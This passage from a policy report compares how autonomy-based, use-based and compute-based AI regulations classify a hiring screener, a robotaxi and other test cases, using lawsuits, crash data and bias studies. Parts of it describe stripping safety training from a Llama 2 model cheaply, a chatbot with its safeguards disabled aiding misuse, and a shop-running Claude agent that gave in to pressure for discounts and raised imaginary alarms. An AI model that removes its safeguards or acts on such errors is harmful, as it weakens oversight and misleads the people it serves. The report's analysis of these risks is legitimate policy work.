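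According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments, and allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Employers must give notice before using a covered tool and explain its role in plain language within 30 days of an adverse decision, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*. The privacy group EPIC objects that the law exempts many industries and that only the attorney general can enforce it. Rejected applicants can correct wrong information and sometimes obtain a human review, but they can't sue under the law.

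New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses an automated hiring tool. The audit compares selection rates by sex, race and combinations of the two, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. The law sets no maximum disparity, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law. The city's rules cover only tools whose score outweighs every other criterion or can overrule a human's conclusion, so an employer can avoid the audit by describing the score as one factor among several.

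Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but the city has rarely looked for violations. When New York State's comptroller audited enforcement in December 2025, city officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

California instead amended its existing employment regulations. Since October 2025, these have stated that discrimination through an automated system is unlawful and required employers to keep the system's data for four years. They don't require employers to test for bias, but a court can consider whether an employer did, which gives employers a reason to test. The regulations also treat a company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf as the employer's agent. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred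 employers from citing their use of AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

### Mobley v. Workday

The main question in *Mobley v. Workday* is whether federal law also treats a software vendor as an agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

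The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let the case continue. Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be directly liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting candidates, whether software or a person performs that function. A spreadsheet vendor is not an agent, even if an employer uses its software to filter out everyone over forty, because the software plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

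The judge dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated on purpose. At that stage she had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

The case has since grown. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the bar for this step as low. In June 2026 Judge Lin let applicants outside California bring claims under that state's law because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also allowed a claim to proceed that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in their work history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in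 Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday denies the claims and says its tools consider only qualifications.

More than 15,000 people had joined the age claim by 10 November 2026, when Workday asked the court to split it into individual cases. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people. It also says that plaintiffs reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak evidence, since most job applications end in rejection or silence however the employer screens them. The data the plaintiffs obtained does not include applicants' ages, so their expert could not analyse age. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

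### Advising a recruiter, or rejecting applicants unseen

Workday argues in its defence that employers make the decisions. FLI's autonomy test also depends on how much the software does without a person, so the two configurations of the screener need separate classifications.

Neither configuration is general. To have strong intelligence, the screener would have to judge applicants as well as an expert recruiter does, and speed alone does not show that it can. Assuming it cannot, the version that only advises has no strong properties and belongs in RT-0.

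The version that rejects applicants without human review is harder to classify. FLI counts financial trading bots as strongly autonomous, and they too can turn a score into a consequential act with nobody checking. On that comparison, the automatic version has strong autonomy and belongs in RT-1, where it needs a safety audit. This is debatable because comparing a score with a cut-off and sending an email is hardly a complex action, and FLI says image classifiers are not autonomous. Under Aguirre's wording, the advisory version also belongs in RT-1, because an employer can easily make it reject everyone below a chosen score.

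Under FLI's test, each version of the software would move up a tier if the vendor could prove that it was better than expert recruiters. The prompt-based screener does the same job as the purpose-built product but starts in a higher tier because it runs on a general, expert-level model. It would be in RT-2 as an adviser and possibly RT-3 if it sent rejections by itself.

EU data protection law already distinguishes between the two configurations. It restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and its recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A recruiter who always follows the ranking may therefore not count as human involvement.

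| Rule | Result | Deciding fact | Main duty | Change that would alter the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, by use | High-risk, both configurations | Ranking applicants profiles them | Risk management, bias checks, human oversight | Only copying CV details into a form |
| EU and California, by compute | Below every tier | 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP, and outputs only scores | None | Using a frontier model, whose developer would owe the duties |
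| FLI, advisory | RT-0 | A recruiter decides | None | Switching on automatic rejection |
| FLI, automatic | RT-1 | Rejects people with no review | Safety audit | A recruiter properly reviews each rejection |
| Aguirre, both configurations | RT-1 | Automatic rejection is easy to add | Possibly a safety case | Giving written comments instead of scores |

### Experiments on biased screening

An experiment on people using such tools suggests that the difference between RT-0 and RT-1 matters less than it seems. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with advice from a simulated AI, and controlled which racial group the AI favoured. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose equally qualified white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, up to 90%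 of the time.

The participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake, and professional recruiters might be less likely to follow bad advice. Even so, the result supports the EU's decision to regulate tools that influence hiring decisions as well as tools that make them.

The bias in that experiment was artificial. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for real bias. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. The researchers assigned the candidates' apparent sex and race at random, so differences in average scores come from the identity and not from the qualifications. The models scored women higher and Black men lower than otherwise similar candidates. The researchers estimate that, with a fixed cut-off, these biases could change a candidate's chance of being hired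 by one to three percentage points.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Auditors should test combinations of sex and race, because testing sex alone in these models would show only that women did better.

### Large harm without a catastrophe

A gap of two percentage points is hard for any single applicant to notice, but a popular screener repeats the gap at every employer that uses it. If a screener handled 10 million applications from Black men, the bias would cause about 200,000 of them to fail. That scale is realistic, since Workday's software processed roughly 1.1 billion applications in the period the lawsuit covers, according to Chang.

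The lost wages might total more than a billion dollars, but they accumulate through separate decisions by many employers, so this harm is outside the working definition of catastrophic risk. People can also reverse much of the damage, because an employer can switch the screener off, a vendor can correct it, and a court can award compensation. Such remedies could not undo a deadly epidemic or a permanent loss of control.

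A faulty update would come closer to the threshold. If it made a widely used screener reject every woman for a week, the losses could be very large and would have one cause and one date. But employers would still have the applications and could read them again.

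## Classifying a robotaxi

The fifth test case is a taxi that carries paying passengers on public roads with no driver or attendant. A driving mistake can kill someone within seconds, yet no scheme puts the taxi in its top tier, and most of the law that governs it is vehicle law. The real-world example is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

### The SAE levels

SAE International, the engineering body whose scale Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted for AI agents, grades driving automation from 0 to 5:

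- **Level 0.** A person drives. The car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency.
- **Level 1.** The car steers or controls its speed, but not both together.
- **Level 2.** The car does both, and the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time.
- **Level 3.** The car drives itself in specified conditions, but someone must sit in the driver's seat and take over when it requests help.
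- **Level 4.** The car drives with no human supervision in specified conditions, such as a mapped city in mild weather.
- **Level 5.** The car can drive anywhere and in any conditions. No such car exists yet.

The test case is at Level 4. Waymo's cars are also at Level 4, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers.

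As with the scales for AI agents, a higher level does not necessarily mean more danger. A shuttle that circles one car park at walking pace can also be Level 4. Level 2 has a risk that Level 4 lacks, because it relies on a driver to supervise the machine. Supervising is monotonous and, as IIHS points out, many drivers trust the machine too much.

Waymo's cars can contact a remote worker in unusual situations. Waymo says that the worker only supplies information and that an outside audit found the system to be autonomous by industry standards. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) note in *Rise of the machines*, the full paper behind the IIHS announcement, that the federal crash data use one category for both remote driving and remote advice. The data therefore cannot show whether remote workers across the industry drive the cars or only advise them.

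### Better than people, or better than experts

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) classes autonomous vehicles as having strong autonomy but not strong generality, so a robotaxi is in at least RT-1. If it also matches expert human drivers, it has strong intelligence and moves to RT-2, the same tier as OpenAI's o3. FLI does not say whether robotaxis meet that standard.

Waymo has published the most evidence. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The company estimates that this rate is 82% lower than the 3.77 that average human drivers would have had on the same streets.

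Waymo's crash count comes from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator. The figure for human drivers comes from police records in the same areas. Waymo raises that figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a journal article, applied the same general method to the first 56.7 million miles.

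Three IIHS researchers instead read the crash reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Injury crashes | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Another measure | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
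| San Francisco | 90% fewer injury crashes | 35% fewer police-reportable crashes |

The San Francisco figures measure different kinds of crash, and the choice of comparison group probably matters too. IIHS used the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs, while Waymo adjusted for its concentration in busy districts.

Neither study covers freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper adds that robotaxis often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Empty trips cannot explain most of the difference, because Waymo also found 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. The company says it has not driven far enough to compare death rates. At the US average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved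 in three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven.

The main weakness of FLI's test is its comparison with average drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo has compared its cars' collision avoidance with a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how far they drive. Waymo also found no adequate public data on professional taxi drivers.

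An expert driver would still find Waymo's record hard to beat, since matching it would mean having fewer than one injury crash for every five that an average driver has. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and in most of these the other driver probably hit the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. RT-2 is therefore the more likely tier for a taxi that stays on city streets, but the evidence does not yet support that tier for freeway driving.

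Oddly, under FLI's rules, a driverless taxi that drives worse than an expert needs only an audit, while a better one needs registration before training and official approval of its risk assessment. FLI treats competence as a source of danger, but greater competence makes a driver safer. The RT-2 requirement suits cars well, since a company can estimate deaths or injuries per mile far more easily than the chance that a chatbot will help someone build a weapon.

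Aguirre would exempt self-driving cars from strict liability because they are narrow. But fault can be hard to prove whenever a neural network is driving, so the argument for strict liability does not depend entirely on how general the system is.

### High-risk in the EU, with few direct duties

A robotaxi's driving software is high-risk under the EU AI Act's product route, because a car needs official approval before sale and a software failure would endanger people. The EU's 2026 exclusion for software that serves only convenience or "automation" does not cover software whose failure is dangerous, so the driving software remains high-risk.

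Because cars are in Section B of Annex I, however, Article 2(2) leaves only a few of the Act's provisions in force for them. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these are:

- Article 6(1), which classifies the software as high-risk;
- Article 60a, on testing in real-world conditions;
- Articles 102 to 112, some of which tell the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules.

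Three articles on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test programmes, also apply if vehicle law has taken in the high-risk requirements.

Regulation 2026/1744 added Article 60a and widened the sandbox provision, but kept the basic exemption. In *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, ERTICO, a European transport technology partnership, lists vehicle safety components among the products whose high-risk duties start on 2 August 2028. Under Article 2(2), however, those duties do not apply directly to carmakers.

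The main EU rules for driverless cars are therefore in type-approval law, under which an authority tests and approves a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. A 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires the manufacturer to show that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and gives an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation. This target resembles the numerical bound that FLI wants for RT-2. As adopted, the regulation covered only up to 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. National governments still decide where these cars may drive.

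South Korea lists transport as a high-impact area, so a robotaxi operator there has duties directly under the country's AI law if the system significantly affects safety.

### Permits in California, recalls in Washington

In California, a robotaxi company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to put driverless cars on the road and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. The DMV can attach conditions to its permit, including limits on where the cars may drive.

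The DMV barred Waymo's driverless freeway operations on 11 November 2026 after deciding that they were an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo had already accepted restrictions and made corrections after similar incidents in May. The company could not resume driverless freeway operations until it showed that it had fixed the problem.

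Waymo told Paoletto that the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The order covers only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), but Waymo also suspended freeway trips in its other markets.

The order left every classification unchanged. The cars were still at Level 4, with the same strong properties and training compute as the day before. The DMV could act on evidence about one type of road, which none of the tiers takes into account, without changing the service on city streets.

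The federal government has fewer ways to intervene before an accident. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and a company does not need NHTSA's approval to start a driverless service. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. Companies must report crashes but, IIHS found, not how far their cars drive. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for researchers to calculate a crash rate.

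The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 was written specifically for self-driving vehicles. Under the Act, the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving, and a named company takes responsibility for how it drives. A service with nobody in charge inside the car also needs a licensed operator. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and to permit pilots before then.

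The Act's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison. An earlier British law, from 2018, makes the insurer pay people injured by a car that was driving itself, even if nobody is proved careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Britain already applies a form of strict liability to self-driving cars, which Aguirre would exempt from it.

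### Driving models and their general-purpose parents

Robotaxi companies do not normally publish the training compute of the models in their cars. One published example from the industry is GAIA-1, which the British company Wayve built to generate realistic driving video for training and testing. Wayve reported in 2023 that the main part took 64 Nvidia A100 chips 15 days to train. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, that is about 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's indicator for a general-purpose model and one ten-thousandth of California's threshold. Newer driving models may be much larger and still fall far below both upper-tier thresholds.

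The total can change greatly if a company builds its driving model from a general-purpose one. Waymo did this with EMMA, a 2024 research model built from the smallest version of Google's Gemini 1.0, which Google had distilled from a larger Gemini. EMMA takes in camera images and writes the car's planned path as text.

The EU would count the small Gemini's training compute towards EMMA's total, but not the larger model's. Aguirre would count both. If the larger model was Gemini Ultra, which Epoch AI estimates took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, EMMA would be above the 10^25 FLOP at which Aguirre wants companies to report their compute, but below the limit for his low-compute safe harbour. If the larger model took more than 10^27 FLOP, EMMA could be illegal under his proposal.

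Writing text would probably not make EMMA a general-purpose model in the EU, because the Commission also excludes models that produce text for only a narrow set of tasks. Its RT tier depends on how much general ability the model keeps after the company trains it to drive. If it could still answer questions on many subjects and learn unrelated tasks, FLI's example of cars as narrow systems would no longer apply to it. If it also performed at expert level across those subjects, the taxi would be in RT-3.

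Developers have a good safety reason to use a general parent. Aguirre himself says that relatively small AI systems can drive fairly reliably, but that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough. A car that was never trained on a mattress falling from a lorry may handle one better if its model has already learned how mattresses behave. An automatic ban based on the parent's compute would discourage such designs, even if the finished model could do little except drive. Regulators would do better to treat the parent's compute total as a reason to test the driving model for leftover abilities, and to regulate it according to the results.

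| Rule | Result | Deciding fact | Main duty | Change that would alter the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Level 4 | Drives without supervision in specified conditions | None from the scale itself | Requiring a person in the driver's seat to take over on request |
| FLI | RT-2 on city streets, otherwise RT-1 | Whether it matches expert drivers | Approved risk assessment, or an audit | A general-purpose parent whose broad abilities survive |
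| Aguirre | The same tiers, with fault-based liability | Narrow range of tasks | Safety case in RT-2, possibly one in RT-1 | A parent trained with more than 10^27 FLOP |
| EU, by use | High-risk, but exempt from most direct duties | Cars are in Section B | Vehicle type approval | Moving cars to Section A |
| EU and California, by compute | Below the upper tiers | Low compute and a narrow task | None for the driving model | Training a very large model for general use |

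### When every car has the same fault

A taxi holds only a few people, so a single crash will almost never reach the working threshold for catastrophe, and the harm from separate crashes is not added together.

Cars in a robotaxi fleet share software, so a bad update can put the same fault in all of them overnight, whereas two human drivers rarely make the same mistake at the same moment. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 to stop them driving into highway construction zones, according to a TechCrunch report that KQED links to.

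If a faulty update reached 4,000 cars and one in a hundred had a fatal crash before the company stopped the fleet, about 40 people would die in one day from a single cause. In a fleet of 400,000 cars, one fatal crash per 10,000 cars would kill as many.

Such a failure would have to get through the company's testing, and a car that can't interpret a situation will often stop. But stopping can also cause trouble on a large scale. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked streets while requests to the company's remote staff piled up.

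An attacker could do more harm than an accidental fault because an attacker could choose the time and place and interfere with the company's attempts to stop the cars. In 2015, two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it, and Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. That car had a human driver, who could at least try to respond.

Waymo's crash record provides little evidence about either danger. Waymo calculates its margins of error with a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counting independent events, but crashes from a shared fault are not independent. It also combines results from many software versions, so the average may not describe the next update. The company says it assesses each new version separately before release. A fleet could prevent hundreds of injuries a year and still carry a small risk of causing many in a single day.

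None of the schemes moves a robotaxi to a higher tier as the number of cars grows. The SAE scale grades the automation in a vehicle, FLI counts properties of a system, and training compute is the same for one copy as for a million. The EU considers the number of users when it decides whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk, but only for general-purpose models. A regulator could partly account for fleet size in RT-2 by calculating the "risk of major harm" for the whole fleet instead of for each car.

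Vehicle law addresses the problem more directly. EU type approval includes UN rules on cybersecurity and on how manufacturers manage software updates. A recall can cover every car with the same defect. The EU's limit on small production runs also restricts how fast one type of driverless car can spread.

A permit could also require staged updates. If a company installed the faulty update on 40 of its 4,000 cars first, the expected number of fatal crashes would be 0.4, compared with 40 if it updated the whole fleet. The fault might then show up as a near miss or a minor collision while the other 3,960 cars were still running the old software.

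## Where the schemes disagree, and which disagreements matter for catastrophic risk

The table below lists the classifications of all five test cases and their variants. The autonomy column uses the Future of Life Institute (FLI) tiers, the use column follows the EU AI Act, and the compute column covers the EU and California thresholds.

| System | Autonomy-graded | Use-based | Compute-based |
|---|---|---|---|
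| Chat assistant, conversation only | RT-2: general and expert, but only answers questions | Transparency tier: sold for general purposes | Top tier in both: more than 10^26 FLOP |
| Chat assistant with tools | RT-3: also completes many-step tasks alone | Transparency tier: tools do not change its purpose | Top tier in both: same model |
| Coding agent | RT-2 or RT-3: breadth of expert performance | Transparency tier: programming is not a listed use | Lower EU tier, none in California: 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
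| Protein-design model | RT-1: expert at one type of task | Lowest class, or excluded as research: not a listed use | Probably no tier: does not generate language |
| Game player | RT-1, or RT-2 if it can learn other games | Lowest class: not a listed use | No tier: narrow task |
| Hiring screener, advisory | RT-0: a recruiter decides | High-risk: ranks applicants | No tier: outputs only scores |
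| Hiring screener, automatic | RT-1: rejects people with no review | High-risk: ranks applicants | No tier: outputs only scores |
| Hiring screener made from a prompt | RT-2, possibly RT-3 if it sends rejections | High-risk: ranks applicants | Top tier, but the duties fall on the model's developer |
| Robotaxi | RT-2 on city streets: drives alone and probably matches experts | High-risk, with few direct duties: failure endangers people | Below the upper tiers: narrow task, low compute |

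### Which schemes reverse each other

Two schemes reverse a pair of systems when they rank the two in opposite orders. This comparison excludes the prompt-based screener, whose compute tier belongs to another company's model, and places the coding agent in RT-3. The remaining eight rows make 28 pairs.

- Autonomy and use reverse ten pairs.
- Compute and use reverse nine.
- Autonomy and compute reverse one.

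Nearly all the conflict comes from the use-based rules, which rank the hiring screener and the robotaxi above the chat assistant and the coding agent. The autonomy and compute rules rank only one pair in opposite orders. The autonomy rules place the coding agent above the conversation-only assistant because it acts alone, while the compute rules place it below because its model is much smaller. This disagreement disappears if the agent belongs in RT-2.

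A reversal in ranking doesn't matter for catastrophic risk when neither system is dangerous, and schemes that agree can all miss the same risk. All three schemes put the protein model at or near the bottom, so a reader who only counted reversals would conclude that it needs little attention.

### Four questions about each disagreement

A disagreement matters for catastrophic risk if a dangerous system ends up on the lenient side of it. Four questions help to identify such cases:

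1. Could the system contribute to catastrophic harm?
2. Does a scheme leave it without a relevant duty?
3. Would the duty that another scheme imposes reduce the harm?
4. Can a cheap change move the system to a lower tier, or keep it in one?

The table ranks the disagreements by the answers, starting with the most important.

| Disagreement | Catastrophic harm? | Missed by | Would another scheme's duty help? | Cheap change? |
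|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Coding agent on an open model | Plausible, through hacking | EU and California | Yes, if it applies to the base developer before release | Yes: distillation or a sparse design |
| 2. Protein-design model | Disputed | EU and California | Partly: an audit could reveal a danger | Yes: a smaller version |
| 3. Frontier assistant below 10^26 FLOP | Yes | California | Yes, and the EU already imposes one | Sometimes: stop training just below the line |
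| 4. Frontier assistant without tools | Yes | EU use rules, but not EU compute rules | Partly | Yes: switch off the browser |
| 5. Robotaxi | Only through a shared fault or an attack | None, because vehicle law applies | Little | No |
| 6. Hiring screener | No | Compute rules, and FLI if advisory | Not for this kind of harm | Yes: have a recruiter send the rejections |

The order of the top two is debatable. An engineered epidemic could kill far more people than a hacking campaign, so anyone who weighs severity most heavily might rank the protein model first. The coding agent ranks first here because leading open models have already produced working attacks, and an attacker using such a model needs no laboratory.

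### The coding agent

A model of the test case's size has not matched GLM-5.3, the open model that turned Firefox's security fixes into attacks, but training compute is a poor measure of how far behind it is. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that many improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, raise ability as much as multiplying training compute by five would, and some as much as multiplying it by more than 20. A fivefold gain would make the 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP base model perform like one trained with about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, so it adds almost nothing to the total a regulator counts.

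Small models are also improving quickly. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) examined benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach an average score of 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year. He warns that developers may have tuned some models to the tests.

The EU requires the base model's developer to have a copyright policy and a training summary, neither of which addresses hacking, and California imposes no duties on the developer. Both sets of rules would therefore miss the agent if it became good enough at hacking to pose a catastrophic risk.

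FLI's rules would help mainly through the base model. Generality and expert-level intelligence put a model in RT-2 before anyone turns it into an agent. The developer would therefore have to register before training and get a risk assessment approved before release, while the developer still held the only copy. Autonomy adds the RT-3 duties, but under FLI's wording these fall on the small firm that builds the agent, and an attacker can avoid that firm by downloading the base model.

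Another option is to lower the EU's upper-tier compute threshold to 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would include the test case's base model. A training run of that size costs about $2.8 million, using the same H100 rental assumptions as before. But sparse models such as Qwen3-Coder-Next would still be well below the threshold, and developers could respond by building more of them or by distilling from larger models.

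A threshold low enough to include those models would also cover many harmless ones. Only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 had by the time *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* appeared, and that was before the rapid growth of the past two years.

Limits on the computing power used to run models would work even less well. Puri simulated disinformation, extortion, voice-cloning and similar campaigns with models below 30 billion parameters. Ten old Nvidia V100 chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could handle any of them. The legitimate work he measured, including object recognition for self-driving cars and protein structure prediction, needed more computing power than any of the campaigns, so a limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would also have stopped that work. However, most of the campaigns would cause far less than catastrophic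 harm, and he did not show that models of this size could carry them all out successfully.

### The protein model

Researchers disagree about whether protein models make a real attack more likely, but a related case shows how easily someone can misuse a narrow design tool. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed tens of thousands, including known chemical weapons agents. The program produced only designs, and making any of the molecules would have been a separate and difficult task.

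Qureshi and colleagues argue that a chatbot with its safeguards disabled could supply much of the knowledge that a novice user of a protein model lacks, though not the laboratory or the materials. None of the schemes covers what two systems from different companies can do together.

No law in force gives the maker of the protein model a duty related to biological weapons. As part of FLI's RT-1 audit, testers try to make the system misbehave, which might reveal a dangerous ability. But FLI sets no pass mark for the audit and does not limit who may download an RT-1 system. The revoked US order only required developers to report on their models, and a developer could have avoided that requirement by releasing a smaller version.

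The number of dangerous tools may be small enough for officials to examine each one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, cites a survey that found 1,107 biological AI tools in 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of the tools classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. The International AI Safety Report puts the share with high misuse potential at 23%, a figure that seems to come from the same survey. If so, 13 of the 57 tools are in the dangerous group, and eight of those are fully open. Designating tools individually would suit a group of that size better than any compute threshold, although the eight open tools would be designated only after their release.

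### The frontier assistant

The companies' own assessments suggest that a frontier assistant could contribute to a catastrophe without acting on its own. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers significant help to people with basic technical training. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares companies' safety rules, describes this as a precaution. Anthropic's upper threshold covers help with novel weapons. By April 2026, the company acknowledged that, read literally, this threshold already applied to Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models, but it does not read the threshold that way because it considers the wording a poor measure of the real risk.

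Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are apparently below California's threshold, so the state's law may not cover models that their own developer is worried about. This gap matters less than the first two because the EU's upper tier covers the same models, and a company's tests for the EU also apply to the models its Californian customers use. It would matter more for a company that stayed out of the EU market.

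The disagreement about tools has less effect than the difference between RT-2 and RT-3 suggests, because the EU imposes the same systemic-risk duties on both versions of the assistant, including tests for dangerous abilities. Removing the browser reduces the risk of hacking and loss of control much more than the risk of help with weapons, because the conversation-only version can still give a malicious user dangerous information.

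### The robotaxi and the hiring screener

A robotaxi can contribute to catastrophic harm only if many cars fail together or an attacker takes control of the fleet. RT-2 would require the operator to get a risk assessment approved. EU type approval already does something similar, and California can withdraw permission for a single type of road. None of the three schemes accounts for fleet size, so moving the taxi between their tiers would do little to reduce this risk.

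The disagreement over the hiring screener does not matter for catastrophic risk. A scheme designed to prevent catastrophes could reasonably ignore the screener, provided that another law protects the applicants.

### The cost of putting too much in RT-3

A scheme can also fail by including too many systems. If the coding agent in the test case belongs in RT-3, so do many other agents built on capable models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) considered at least 40 agent products for inclusion, among them GitHub's Copilot agent, Replit's agent and tools from Notion, HubSpot and Workday. The list omits most agents that companies build for their own use.

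Nobody has published figures on how long an RT-3 review would take, so this estimate relies on assumptions. If each of 40 products needs approval four times a year because its model or tools change, and each review takes four person-months, the reviews would take 640 person-months a year, or about 53 full-time reviewers. Each country would need that many if its authority did its own reviews.

If 2,000 companies sold such agents, the authority would need almost 2,700 reviewers at the same rate. If it still had only 53 and divided their time equally among the products, the five most dangerous would together get about seven weeks of one reviewer's time a year, compared with more than six full-time reviewers if there were 40 products.

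FLI's version would in practice take up less of the reviewers' time, because hardly anyone could apply. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) explains that formal verification becomes impractical for neural networks with more than a few thousand neurons. One of the standard successes is an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 neurons. Users would therefore lose ordinary programming tools, while an attacker could keep using a downloaded model. Aguirre's version accepts a safety case based on tests, so the reviewers would have to read all the applications.

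An authority could save work by assessing each model once and letting every product built on it rely on the result. This should work reasonably well for closed models, whose developers keep control of the safeguards, but it works badly for open ones. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. An assessment of the original model would have been little help in judging the altered one.

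### What each scheme does best

Legislators wrote the EU's use-based rules to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so judging them only by their effect on catastrophic risk is unfair. According to Gasiola and colleagues, the AI Act's classes reflect risk to the law's regulatory goals. For hiring and driving, use is the right basis for classification because it determines who gets hurt and which authority has the relevant expertise. The rules can also cover a general agent. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the main question for such an agent is what customers will do with it and which uses are reasonably foreseeable.

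Stretching the use-based rules to cover catastrophic risk would impose the wrong duties. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which presents a safety benchmark for agents, suggests that the Commission's draft guidance on linked AI systems could bring all general-purpose models into the high-risk class. That reading seems too broad, because the draft still starts from a listed use and lets providers exclude listed uses. Even if the reading were right, a chat assistant classified as high-risk because of hiring uses would need bias checks and human oversight of rejections, neither of which prevents someone from asking it about weapons.

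Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU AI Act itself pays little attention to malicious misuse, while the code of practice for general-purpose models requires extensive precautions against it. But the code's safety chapter covers only systemic-risk models, so neither the Act nor the code does much to address misuse of the open coding agent.

Compute thresholds work as a first filter, which *Beyond Training* (2026) calls a "pre-screen", because they put none of the five test cases in the top tier by mistake. But they miss the coding agent and possibly the protein model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes that thresholds give regulators few ways to influence small open models once people start adapting them.

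Autonomy is the criterion most directly related to loss of control. Whatever its training compute or advertised purpose, a system can't escape its operator's control unless it can act independently. Autonomous systems can also fail in ways that no single answer would reveal. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a small office shop. It sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them and at one point tried to contact the company's security team about an imaginary situation. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices but lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it also gave away a games console. The sums were trivial, but the change of setting affected performance as much as the change of model did.

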